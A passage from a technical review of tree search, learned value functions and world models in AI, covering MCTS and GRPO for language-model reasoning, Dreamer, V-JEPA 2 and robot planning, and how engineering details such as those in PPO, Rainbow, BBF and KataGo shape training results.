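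If the program samples a new step on every visit, each step's visit count stays at one and its value rests on a single estimate, so errors don't average out. If the program returns to steps already in the tree, their priors are so small that PUCT's exploration term almost disappears. After 100 simulations with c = 1, as in the earlier two-move example, the term adds about 0.00007 to the score of a step the search has tried once. The search would therefore keep choosing a step with a lucky first estimate of 0.6 over one at 0.5, and would hardly explore. Jang also thinks the rule might be too greedy and settle on obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

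A program can avoid tiny probabilities by sampling a few steps, treating them as the only moves and giving them equal priors. But if the sample doesn't include the step that matters, searching longer from that position won't find it. Several of the sampled steps may also express the same idea in different words.

Values are also harder to learn for reasoning chains than for Go. A Go position contains everything that affects the rest of the game except the players' skill, while a reasoning chain can contain a mistake that the network later corrects. Guo and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, and that the problem grows as chains get longer. Formal proofs are easier in this respect because software checks every step, and DeepMind's AlphaProof relied on such checks.

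Jang nevertheless says "the jury is still out" on tree-structured reasoning, and he wouldn't rule out a return of forward search in some form different from AlphaGo's. He thinks this kind of search suits mathematics better than, say, a business negotiation, because in mathematics a solver can back up and see which paths look good.

### Later results with trees

Some later systems respond to the obstacles DeepSeek reported. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts MCTS inside reinforcement learning and avoids defining a reasoning step by cutting the text every 256 tokens. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the tree can be up to 64 levels deep. In tests with pieces of 128 to 1,024 tokens, the search produced fewer branches and was less likely to find a correct solution when the pieces were longer. Training lasted 100 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without human-written examples,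 for 10,400. *DeepSearch* therefore shows how to build such a loop, but doesn't test DeepSeek's claim that the loop stalls at scale.

Other systems use trees mainly to produce training data. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), by researchers from Salesforce and the University of Minnesota, groups rStar-Math (2025) with systems in which MCTS-style trees label steps offline for a verifier or work alongside a learned value function. According to the rStar-Math paper's subtitle, small language models "can master math reasoning". Such success is compatible with DeepSeek's report. Guo and colleagues expected MCTS to help when a good value function was available, but they struggled to improve theirs over repeated rounds.

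*Empirical-MCTS* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searches over whole answers instead of assigning values to individual steps. Each node in its tree is a complete answer together with the instructions that produced it. A language model compares each new answer with its parent, scores both, rewrites the instructions and records any general lessons in a memory that the system also uses on later problems.

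With DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus as the underlying network, the system scored 73.3 percent on AIME 2025. Repeated sampling, which uses no tree search, scored 70.0 percent, and LLaMA-Berry, an earlier tree-search method, scored 63.3 percent. The contest has 30 questions, so the system beat repeated sampling by one question. On a much harder set of problems, the system scored 4.17 percent, LLaMA-Berry 2.08 percent and repeated sampling zero. Over four runs, that would be two correct answers in 48 attempts for the system and one for LLaMA-Berry.

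The ablation is more informative. Lu and colleagues ran it on AIME 2025 with a different network, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

| Version | Accuracy after 8 rounds |
|---|---|
| Full system | 76.7% |
| Without rewritten instructions | 66.7% |
| Without memory or rewritten instructions | 63.3% |
| Plain MCTS | 56.7% |
| Repeated sampling | 56.7% |

Plain tree search did no better than repeated sampling. The gains came from comparing answers in pairs, rewriting the instructions and remembering lessons. A system without tree search might also be able to do these things.

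Lu and colleagues did not hold compute equal either. Every round of their system includes a long evaluation as well as a new answer. On the harder problems, Google's Gemini 3 Flash by itself scored 19.79 percent at a cost of $1.51. With their system, it scored 35.42 percent at $5.24, beating Gemini 3 Pro's 23.44 percent at $3.40. However, the cost comparison does not include Flash with $5.24 of repeated sampling.

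### Training without a value function

DeepSeek trained R1 without tree search, a step verifier or a learned value function. Its method, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and gives answer i an *advantage*, a score relative to the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. According to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each group had 16 answers, and a program checked whether they were correct. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so a correct answer has a larger effect when it is rare.

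GRPO uses the group mean in place of a learned baseline, in effect estimating the value of the question from 16 samples. GRPO does not estimate the value of points within an answer, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the mistakes in an answer that turned out right. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all are right, the network learns nothing from the group.

This may partly explain why the method depends on a capable starting network. Guo and colleagues found no meaningful improvement on AIME when they began with networks of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Networks with at least 32 billion parameters improved substantially. A 7-billion-parameter network that specialised in mathematics also benefited, so size wasn't the only condition. It scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary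 version.

The usual alternative to GRPO is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This network is often about as large as the policy. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter network. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the setting λ at 0.95, but nearly matched it with λ at 1. A lower λ makes training rely more on the value network's predictions and less on the actual result. At 1, the final reward has full direct weight on every token, but at 0.95 it has only 0.6 percent of that weight on a token 100 places before the end. So PPO did best when it relied least on the value network's predictions within the answer. GRPO's main remaining advantage in this test was that it needed less computation and tuning.

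Better step values can still help. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* cites earlier work in which "process advantage verifiers", which estimate how much a step improves the chance of success, made reinforcement learning up to six times as sample-efficient. The failures with value functions may therefore show that they are hard to train, more than that a good one wouldn't help.

### Choosing where to branch

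Tree-structured training estimates step values without a separate value network. The program takes a finished chain of reasoning, goes back to an earlier point and has the network continue from there. If the original succeeded and two new continuations fail, the step the original took after the fork probably mattered. Each fork requires generating more text, so a training run can include only a few per chain.

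*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* tests ways of choosing the fork. For each question, the network writes four chains and the program forks each one once, adding two continuations, which makes 12 answers. A branch then gets the advantage

A = [(V − V̄) + (V − μ)] / √L

where V is the average reward of the answers on that branch, V̄ the average for the whole tree, μ the average among continuations from the same fork, and L the number of answers on the branch. Suppose half of all the answers in the tree are correct, but only one of three continuations from a fork is. That continuation gets an advantage of 1.17 and the other two get −0.83.

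To choose where to fork a chain, the program stops at up to 16 line breaks, adds the words "So the final answer is" at each, and reads the probabilities the network gives to the next token. It forks just before the step that changed these probabilities most. For mathematics, this uses about 1 percent of the compute in a training step.

In the main ablation, the network was OLMo-3-7B and the score was its average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

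| Fork placement | Update rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the remaining text | Modified | 19.5% |
| Most surprising wording | Modified | 20.7% |
| Largest change in the predicted answer | Modified | 23.3% |
| Largest change, reading four answer tokens | Modified | 26.8% |
| Largest change in the predicted answer | Standard GRPO | 15.2% |

Choosing forks by the change in the predicted answer scored 2.6 points higher than the best alternative. Replacing the modified update rule with standard GRPO, with the same tree and forks, lowered the score by 8.1 points. The two update rules differ in how far a single update can raise a token's probability and in how much weight long answers get. In this experiment, these apparently minor differences had about three times the effect of choosing better forks.

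That ratio is only a rough guide. Reading four answer tokens instead of one raised the gain over forking in the middle from 3.8 to 7.3 points, almost as large as the effect of the update rule. But reading two tokens gave 22.8 percent, slightly less than reading one, so some of these differences may be noise. Each score also comes from the point in training with the best average on the same problems, which inflates every score. The benefit of better forks also varied between networks, from 4.2 points on mathematics with Nemotron-9B to 0.9 with Qwen3-4B. On programming tasks, Nemotron did slightly better with forks in the middle. After training, continuations from a fork in Qwen's chains reached the same answer 63 percent of the time, so Qwen could learn little from comparing them.

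All versions used the same number of answers per question, which makes this one of the fairer tests of tree-structured training. However, it compares trees only with other trees, not with a learned value function. It relies on an earlier paper on a method called TreeRL for the claim that trees beat separate chains at an equal sampling budget.

### Whether a long chain is a kind of search

R1 does not use tree search, but its chains of thought often resemble a search written out in words. It tries an approach, finds a contradiction, then goes back and tries another. Reinforcement learning may have taught the network to search, or it may have made good first attempts more likely, reducing the need for search.

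Several observations fit the idea that R1-Zero learned to search. DeepSeek did not instruct it to reconsider its work, but during training its chains grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while reflecting. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in training, accuracy and chain length both jumped. The finished R1 also writes more on harder problems, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A long chain also has an advantage over separate samples, because later attempts can use the results of earlier ones.

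In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives an explanation closer to the second interpretation. He says training can move the correct answer to the top if it is already among the starting network's 15 or so most probable answers. The AIME figures are compatible with this, since a network with a 15.6 percent chance of solving each question on each try would have a 92 percent chance of solving it within 15 tries. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but the starting network may well have been able to produce many of the answers that R1-Zero later gave reliably. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the starting network's training text contained a good deal of mathematical reasoning and some answers written by OpenAI's models, so the habit of checking and backtracking may not have been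 new.

If R1 does search, it doesn't search very effectively. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports an experiment in which players combine elements to discover new ones. R1 came close to human performance, but it tried more new combinations that failed than people or OpenAI's o1 did, and no more that worked. Guo and colleagues likewise found that R1's chains can get trapped in a wrong line of reasoning, which is why separate samples still help it. Guo and colleagues suggest that voting or MCTS could complement long chains.

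Much of a long chain may also have little to do with finding the answer. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* examines one chain by having the network complete it 16 times from each of 128 points. Only eight steps changed the chance of success by 25 percentage points or more, and over one stretch every completion was correct, so the outcome was already settled. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows why chain length is a poor measure of how much searching a chain contains.

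If training mainly makes the network more likely to give answers it could already produce, then sampling the starting network enough times, with a reliable verifier, should solve most of the problems that R1-Zero solves with one chain. If training taught the network to search, its long chains should also solve problems that the starting network almost never solves with the same total number of tokens. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-4o cannot distinguish between these interpretations because it uses two different networks. A fair test would have to compare the same network before and after training.

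## Learned world models in robotics, video and text environments

Most of the game-playing programs described so far could practise in a perfect simulator of the game. MuZero learned its own world model, but it could always correct that model by playing the real game. A robot in a kitchen or a program using a website has no perfect simulator and can't practise as easily. If search, learned values and a world model work together only with a perfect simulator, they will contribute much less to these tasks than they did to Go.

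A system can use a world model in three ways. A robot arm that has to lift a cup can *plan* with the model, predicting the results of several movements before choosing one. It can *practise* inside the model during training, then act on its policy alone. Learning to predict can also shape the network's internal *representation*, since a network that predicts how cups move has probably learned to recognise handles. Planning takes compute at every action and practice takes it during training, while shaping the representation adds no compute when the robot acts. This third use also tolerates errors best. A wrong prediction can mislead a plan, and a policy can learn to exploit it in practice, but the internal features may still be useful.

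### Dreamer and imagined practice

The Dreamer programs are the main example of practice inside a world model. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their common design. An encoder compresses each observation into a small internal state that keeps enough information to reconstruct the observation. A second network predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and smaller networks predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. The policy then practices on sequences generated by the world model instead of acting in the real environment.

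These sequences are short, so a value function has to estimate the reward beyond them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the training target for step t as

Rₜ = rₜ + γ · [(1 − λ) · v(zₜ₊₁) + λ · Rₜ₊₁]

where rₜ is the predicted reward, v(zₜ₊₁) is the estimated value of the next imagined state and γ is the discount for later rewards. As in PPO, a higher λ gives less weight to the value function's estimates. Here the rewards are themselves predictions, so a higher λ makes training depend more on the world model, much as a deeper search does.

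The third version, DreamerV3, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes of gathering materials and making tools. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it was the first algorithm to do this from scratch without human examples, and every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. A simplified set of actions for making tools made the task somewhat easier.

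The paper also tested which training signals matter. In one test, the reward and value predictions could not shape the internal state, and in another, the reconstruction of observations could not. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This fits the EfficientZero results, in which the consistency loss was the most important addition, and suggests that much of Dreamer's success comes from the representation its world model learns.

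### Minecraft from recordings alone

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed real practice altogether in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not act in the game until the final test. First, a network with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Next, it learned to imitate the players and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, with a penalty for moving far from the imitated behaviour. The penalty probably also protects against errors in the world model by keeping the policy close to actions in the recordings.

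The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, but found a diamond in only 0.7 percent. They also trained Gemma 3, a Google network for text and images, to imitate the same players, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. An earlier OpenAI agent that learned from 270,000 hours of web video rarely got further than making sticks.

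An ablation of Dreamer 4 tested the world model separately as a starting point for a policy and as a place to practice. An imitation policy that started from the world model did better than one that started from Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3's original training had used far more data and compute. This comparison has a flaw, because the world model learned from all the recordings while the Gemma 3 policy learned only from the parts that accomplished a task. Practice inside the world model then raised success rates further, most of all for the hardest items, and the agent reached each item faster. Because Dreamer 4 doesn't search when it acts, the experiment doesn't show whether planning would have helped.

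Reaching a diamond takes about 24,000 actions, or 20 minutes at 20 actions per second. But Dreamer 4's training discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per action, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3 percent of its value. Imagined practice therefore improved fairly short skills, and the researchers supplied the overall plan, a fixed sequence of tasks that leads to the diamond.

### What interactive video can sustain

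Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with five in Oasis, an earlier world model of Minecraft. The Oasis score was lower because large structures that nobody had built kept appearing after the player placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause.

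Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates interactive scenes from a text description and covers a much wider range of places. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a Transformer news feature on alternatives to language models, agents can stay in these scenes for only a few minutes and do little more than walk and jump. Hafner and colleagues could not include Genie 3 in their comparison because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, which are not enough controls for Minecraft.

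A generated world can look realistic and still be a poor place to train an agent. World Labs, which builds a similar system, says such worlds show "what a viewer would see, not what is". If a wall can disappear while the agent looks away, the agent may learn to get past it by looking away instead of finding the door.

### Planning towards a picture of the goal

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from video by predicting an internal representation of hidden parts instead of their pixels. The system can therefore ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Unlike a value-equivalent world model, which leaves out what doesn't affect reward, V-JEPA 2 leaves out what is hard to predict. That can include details that matter a great deal, such as whether a cup is about to slip.

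The network first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. The researchers then froze it and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, to predict how a robot's actions change the first network's representation. The second network trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, without rewards or task labels.

The robot receives an image of the goal. The system looks for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is close to that image in the compressed representation, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new camera image. With this method, robot arms in two laboratories grasped and moved unfamiliar objects, although the researchers had collected no training data in either.

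V-JEPA 2 plans without a learned policy or value function. Instead, it scores actions by how close their predicted results are to an image of the goal. This works only when the goal is near. For example, a robot that has to open a drawer before putting a cup inside must first make the scene look less like the goal image. Assran and colleagues handled such cases by supplying images of intermediate goals, so here too people divided the task into short pieces.

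### Tree search as a teacher for robots

Robot policies might also benefit from search and learned values without a learned world model. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied policy networks that produce actions from camera images and an instruction. These policies could often produce the right behaviour but couldn't pick it out. On a set of simulated tasks, they succeeded in 33 percent of single attempts, but when they had 32 attempts at a task, at least one succeeded 92 percent of the time.

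The SVA system leaves the policy unchanged and trains a separate value network. During training, Monte Carlo tree search tries the policy's proposed actions in a simulator that can return to any earlier point, and records how well each one turns out. The value network, which has 0.8 billion parameters, learns to predict these results. After training, SVA doesn't need the simulator. The policy proposes several actions and the value network picks one, with a penalty for uncertain estimates.

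The ablation uses the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as the policy on EB-Navigation, a simulated test in which an agent must find objects in a home.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full SVA | 56.11% |
| Value network trained without tree search | 50.83% |
| Majority vote in place of the value network | 43.33% |
| Single candidate | 39.17% |

SVA gains 16.9 points over a single candidate. A value network trained on the policy's ordinary attempts accounts for 11.7 of those points, and tree search accounts for the other 5.3. The percentages are consistent with 360 attempts per version, so search adds 19 successes. That is about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance, whereas the value network's advantage over voting is about 3.5 standard errors. Navigation episodes also last at most 20 steps, so a deep search has few future steps to examine.

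Switching to a larger policy helped less than adding SVA. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 38.06 percent on EB-Navigation with a single candidate, slightly below the smaller network. On EB-Habitat, a test of household tasks, it scored 47.22 percent, compared with 42.78 for the smaller network alone and 57.22 for the smaller network with SVA. The comparison favours SVA because its value network had trained on other episodes of the same tests, and it leaves out the compute used to search in the simulator.

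The benefit carried over to real robots. Across five tasks, with 250 attempts for each method, SVA raised the success rate from 42.8 to 55.6 percent. Its value network had also learned from 500 real demonstrations. But SVA still required people to build a simulator that could reset itself and detect success. Xie and colleagues suggest that a learned world model might eventually replace the simulator.

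### A language model joined to a world model

*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a learned world model to play text adventure games. The world model comes from UniZero, a MuZero-style system, and learns from play. The language model, which has 3 billion parameters, takes the game's text as input and assigns a probability to each available action. At the first move of each search, PriorZero averages these probabilities with those of the policy learned alongside the world model. Later positions in the tree exist only as internal states, with no text for the language model to process, so the search uses only the learned policy there.

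In one game, the agent kept entering a closet to the north and coming out again. The learned policy still favoured going north, but the language model assigned most of its probability to going west, back towards the hallway, and the combined search broke the loop.

The order of training mattered a great deal. The world model trains alone at first, then takes 2,000 training steps for every 200 by the language model, which learns from the value function's estimates. In an ablation, the language model was trained from the start and so learned from the errors of an untrained value function. Performance collapsed in Zork1, a long game of over 300 steps, and was mediocre in the shorter Detective. A language model that was never updated during training helped early on, but progress then levelled off.

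Performance collapsed in both games without tree search. But search also provides the learned policy's training targets, so this doesn't isolate the benefit of looking ahead. Numerical errors may have worsened the result in Detective, and Xiong and colleagues ran each failed version only once.

PriorZero's advantage from the language model is also uneven. On 18 levels of the grid-based game BabyAI, it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.79 for UniZero alone. In one level, UniZero learned nothing useful while PriorZero scored 0.96. If UniZero scored about zero there, it did slightly better than PriorZero on average across the other 17 levels. Replacing the language model with a 7-billion-parameter one improved learning in Zork1 but mainly made results more variable in Detective.

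### Rules written as a program

A language model can also write the world model as code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game's rules and records of five games played with random moves. Gemini turned the rules into a Python program. The researchers tested the program against the records and returned any errors to Gemini for correction. A tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations per move.

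A world model written as code can keep small prediction errors from building up, since a correct program stays correct however far ahead it runs. In five games without hidden information, the programs predicted at least 99.9 percent of new transitions correctly after an average of 2 to 17 requests to the language model. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the program still predicted only about three-quarters correctly after 500 requests. The player that used this program forfeited 94 percent of its games against a search that used the true rules, because it attempted illegal moves or crashed.

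The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games, but many of its wins came from forfeits. Gemini forfeited all 200 games of backgammon and 189 games of a new chess variant. The players could not see a list of legal moves, so these results mostly show that a program helps an agent follow the rules. Connect Four gives better evidence of stronger play, since the method's search won all 200 games, only three of them by forfeit.

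The language model also wrote value functions, which helped in only two games, a larger version of tic-tac-toe and a bargaining game. In the other games, the search did as well by playing random moves to the end and averaging the results. These findings are weak evidence about learned value functions like AlphaZero's, because the language model wrote each function in a single attempt, without results to correct it, and the researchers chose among them with a tournament.

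In an appendix, Lehrach and colleagues trained policies for 10 million steps inside the same world models that the tree search used, then played the two against each other. The tree search generally won in the games without hidden information. In four games with hidden information, each approach won two. The policies had trained only against random opponents, so training against better ones might have narrowed the gap.

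### Language models as predictors

An agent can ask a language model to predict in words what an action will do, instead of using a program. Language models seem to vary in how well they represent an environment. Transformer's article describes a network that learned to represent the Othello board from lists of moves, and another that gave almost perfect driving directions in New York even though its internal map contained impossible routes.

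WebDreamer uses such predictions to plan actions on websites. In the implementation in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), the system imagines the results of three possible actions three times each, scores each imagined result ten times, and takes the action with the highest average. Choosing one action therefore takes 90 scores. The paper concludes that a world model adds little when the agent already has a tutorial. A tutorial gives the steps directly, so there is less left to work out. Here, the same language model proposes the actions, predicts their results and scores them, so the predictions may contain little that the policy didn't already have.

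### Whether the world models improved by scaling

Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six tests of recognising objects and movements improved with scale. Increasing the training data from 2 million to 22 million videos added 1.0 point, enlarging the model from 300 million to 1 billion parameters added 1.5, and training for longer added 0.8. Higher resolution and longer clips brought accuracy to 88.2 percent, 4.0 points above the starting version. In a separate comparison, filtering one large source of video added 1.4 points, more than the elevenfold increase in data. These tests measure recognition, and robot control may not improve as much.

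Hafner and colleagues improved Dreamer 4's world model through both scale and changes in method. They trained each version for 48 hours and scored how much its videos differed from real ones, so lower scores are better. Changing what the network predicts and how training weights its errors cut the score from 329 to 102 without slowing the network down. Later, using four times as many numbers to describe each frame cut it from 91 to 57. They could use this extra detail because other changes had made each training step about 20 times faster.

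The Dreamer 4 results also suggest that world models can be scaled even when few actions are recorded. When trained with the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, Dreamer 4 achieved 85 percent of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of accuracy and 100 percent on another. It also learned to predict the effects of actions in parts of Minecraft where it had seen video but no actions.

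Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". The comparison implies that further scaling would bring large gains. But first-person video of everyday tasks is much harder to collect than GPT-3's training text was, and some companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

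## How engineering choices change training results

Engineering changes cut Dreamer 4's error score by more than two-thirds without changing how its components would be described. Such choices can decide which of two systems wins a comparison, and it is then easy to mistakenly credit the result to search, a world model or size.

### Random seeds and unreported details

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the program's random choices. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages differed so much that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, and a reader would naturally have concluded that the groups used different algorithms. There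 are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, so a striking split is easier to find than the p-value implies. But researchers at the time often compared algorithms on five runs or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also found large differences between published implementations of the same algorithm.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined why PPO improved on TRPO, the older algorithm it had replaced. PPO's stated advance was "clipping" the change in an action's probability, a simple way to stop any single update from changing the policy too much. The standard PPO code also contained nine smaller changes, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and lowering the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues built a version of PPO without these smaller changes and a version of TRPO with them, and compared both with the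 standard versions on simulated walking and hopping tasks.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with the extras | PPO without the extras | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

On Walker2d, standard PPO beats standard TRPO by 501 points, but without its engineering extras, PPO trails standard TRPO by 56. On Humanoid, TRPO with the extras beats PPO. PPO with the extras but without clipping did about as well as the full version, so clipping, the idea PPO is named for, contributed little here.

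The same problem affects most comparisons between complete systems, including the one between MuZero and R2D2.

### Adding known improvements together

Progress can also come from combining existing improvements. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2018) added six separately published techniques to DQN. Multi-step targets use several real rewards before relying on a value estimate. Prioritised replay repeats surprising experiences more often. Distributional learning predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of the average. Double Q-learning reduces the overestimation of values. A dueling network separates the value of a situation from the advantage of each action, and noisy networks learn how much to explore.

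DQN's median score across 57 Atari games was 79 percent of the human score. The best DQN variant before Rainbow used distributional learning and scored 164 percent. Rainbow scored 223 percent, and it matched DQN's final score after 7 million frames of play, compared with the 200 million DQN needed.

Removing multi-step targets or prioritised replay hurt Rainbow most. Removing double Q-learning made little difference to the median score, although adding it to DQN had clearly helped. Hessel and colleagues suggest that distributional learning, another part of Rainbow, was already limiting overestimates because it put a fixed upper limit on predicted returns. They expected double Q-learning to matter more if that limit were higher. The effect of removing a technique would therefore depend on a setting elsewhere in the agent.

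*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) continues this line of work with BBF, the Atari program that passed human level without tree search. BBF learns values much as SPR does, but it uses a far larger network and updates it eight times for every action in the game. Training this heavily on two hours of play normally damages a network's ability to keep learning. Every 40,000 updates, BBF therefore resets part of its network to random weights and moves the rest partway towards random values, while keeping all its stored experience.

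After each reset, BBF learns from short-term consequences first. Its discount factor starts at 0.97, which gives most weight to the next 33 or so actions, and rises to 0.997, which extends that range to about 333. Over the same period, it reduces the number of real rewards in each target from ten to three, relying more on its value estimates as they improve. A penalty on large weights also limits overfitting. Schwarzer and colleagues credit these choices with making the larger network usable with so little data.

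Whether BBF beats EfficientZero depends on the statistic. BBF averaged 1.045 times the human level over the middle half of runs, a measure less sensitive to extreme games, while EfficientZero averaged about 1.02. EfficientZero had the higher median. These results suggest that a larger network with careful training matched a system with search and a world model on this test, but they don't measure the effect of only enlarging an older program's network.

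### KataGo

The largest measured gain from engineering in this line of work comes from KataGo, David Wu's open-source Go program, which keeps AlphaZero's loop of self-play, tree search and training. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang credits KataGo with a 40-fold reduction in the compute needed to train a strong Go program from scratch, while Wu puts the reduction at 50-fold. They seem to be using different baselines. KataGo's main run took about 12,000 GPU-hours, and a common estimate for AlphaGo Zero is 39 times that, or 464,000 hours on Google's own chips. Wu compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which used the same type of GPU. KataGo overtook ELF's final version after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, while ELF had used thousands for about two weeks.

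Wu removed six techniques one at a time, in shorter runs, and estimated how much each had accelerated training.

| Technique | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Short searches for most moves, full searches for the rest | 1.37 |
| Extra exploration during search, removed again from the training target | 1.25 |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 |
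| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs, such as how close a group is to capture | 1.55 |

The first technique resolves a conflict between training the policy and training the value function. Longer searches give the policy better targets but leave compute for fewer games, and the value function needs many games because each one provides only one result. KataGo plays about three-quarters of its moves after a short search, which reduces the compute each game takes, and trains the policy only on the moves that had a full search.

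The second technique deals with exploration. KataGo forces the search to try some moves more often than PUCT would, so that it can discover good moves the policy overlooks. Training the policy on the raw visit counts would teach it to copy these forced visits, so KataGo first subtracts the ones that the search's results don't justify.

Predicting ownership helps with credit assignment because the final board shows which player controlled each of the 361 points. If White lost because a group in one corner died, the ownership labels identify that corner. With only the result, the network would have to pick it out from hundreds of other possible causes.

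The first four techniques don't depend on the rules of Go, and their speed-ups multiply to 3.6. The last two use knowledge of the game, and their speed-ups multiply to 2.6. All six together give a speed-up of about 9, so a further factor of 5 or 6 must come from elsewhere, such as starting with small networks and replacing them with larger ones during training. These combined figures are rough, because Wu removed the techniques one at a time.

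KataGo partly supports both sides of Sutton's argument. It learned without any human games, and most of its advantage came from general methods. But the Go-specific techniques still cut the remaining compute by more than half, which could determine whether the project was feasible for a developer with 30 GPUs. If Sutton's lesson is right, such techniques will become unnecessary as chips improve. Jang later tried to test this prediction.

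### Rebuilding AlphaGo in 2026

Jang began his project with a question about the bitter lesson. He wanted to know whether he could build a strong Go program without KataGo's techniques by using faster chips and choosing the network size and amount of data with scaling laws. "I have not been successful so far," he told the Dwarkesh Podcast.

The project was cheap by the standards of 2017. The company Prime Intellect donated about $10,000 of computing. Jang spent around $4,000 on exploratory experiments and $3,000 on the final run, and kept some of the rest to let people play the program online. His preliminary estimate for training was 3,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of KataGo's total, though his GPUs were newer. He logged more than 150 experiments in under seven weeks, and an AI coding assistant wrote and ran the code for most of them.

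Jang's early scaling curves misled him. While the code that used tree search to label training positions still had bugs, he collected games from an expert program and measured how well networks of different sizes learned to predict its moves. The curves looked plausible, but he concluded that when the system as a whole doesn't work, such curves may only describe how networks scale on bad data. Networks can improve smoothly with size even when the labels they learn from are faulty. Jang now advises getting a working system first and then fitting scaling laws to it.

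Bugs also make negative results hard to interpret, because when a search-based method fails, the cause may be either the idea or the code. DeepSeek's reported failure with tree search for language models could have either cause. Jang found that his assistant was good at tuning settings and running experiments he had specified, but he often had to suspect a fault and ask the right question before it could find the cause.

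Some of KataGo's complications did turn out to be unnecessary for Jang. He reports, with the warning that nobody has peer-reviewed these findings, that:

- he could alternate between collecting games and training, where larger projects run both at once across many machines;
- the number of simulations per move did not need careful adjustment;
- residual networks did better than transformers at his budget, though the choice mattered less than he had expected;
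- KataGo's extra prediction targets were not needed if training started from a strong enough program.

Training on a 9×9 board remained valuable. Games on the smaller board finish quickly, so the value function soon learns to judge finished positions, and much of that knowledge carries over to the full board. In a fuller transcript of the same Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Jang says some of KataGo's techniques can be dropped but others are still very useful.

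The fourth finding in the list is weaker evidence for scale than it looks. Jang got his strong start by training his program to beat fixed versions of KataGo. KataGo's games already reflect the techniques Wu built into it, so Jang's program got part of their benefit without using them. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network similarly got its strength from Stockfish's search. A real test would start from random play, and Jang was still checking whether his program could do that when he recorded the interview.

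The finished program's strength is also unclear. In April 2026, Jang reported that it had won 80 of 104 games against a recent version of KataGo. A program that trains to beat one opponent can learn that opponent's weaknesses, so this result doesn't establish that Jang's program is the better player. Jang later wrote in *AutoGo*, the project's public code, that his best version "plays OK" but has trouble with life and death, the question of which groups of stones can avoid capture.

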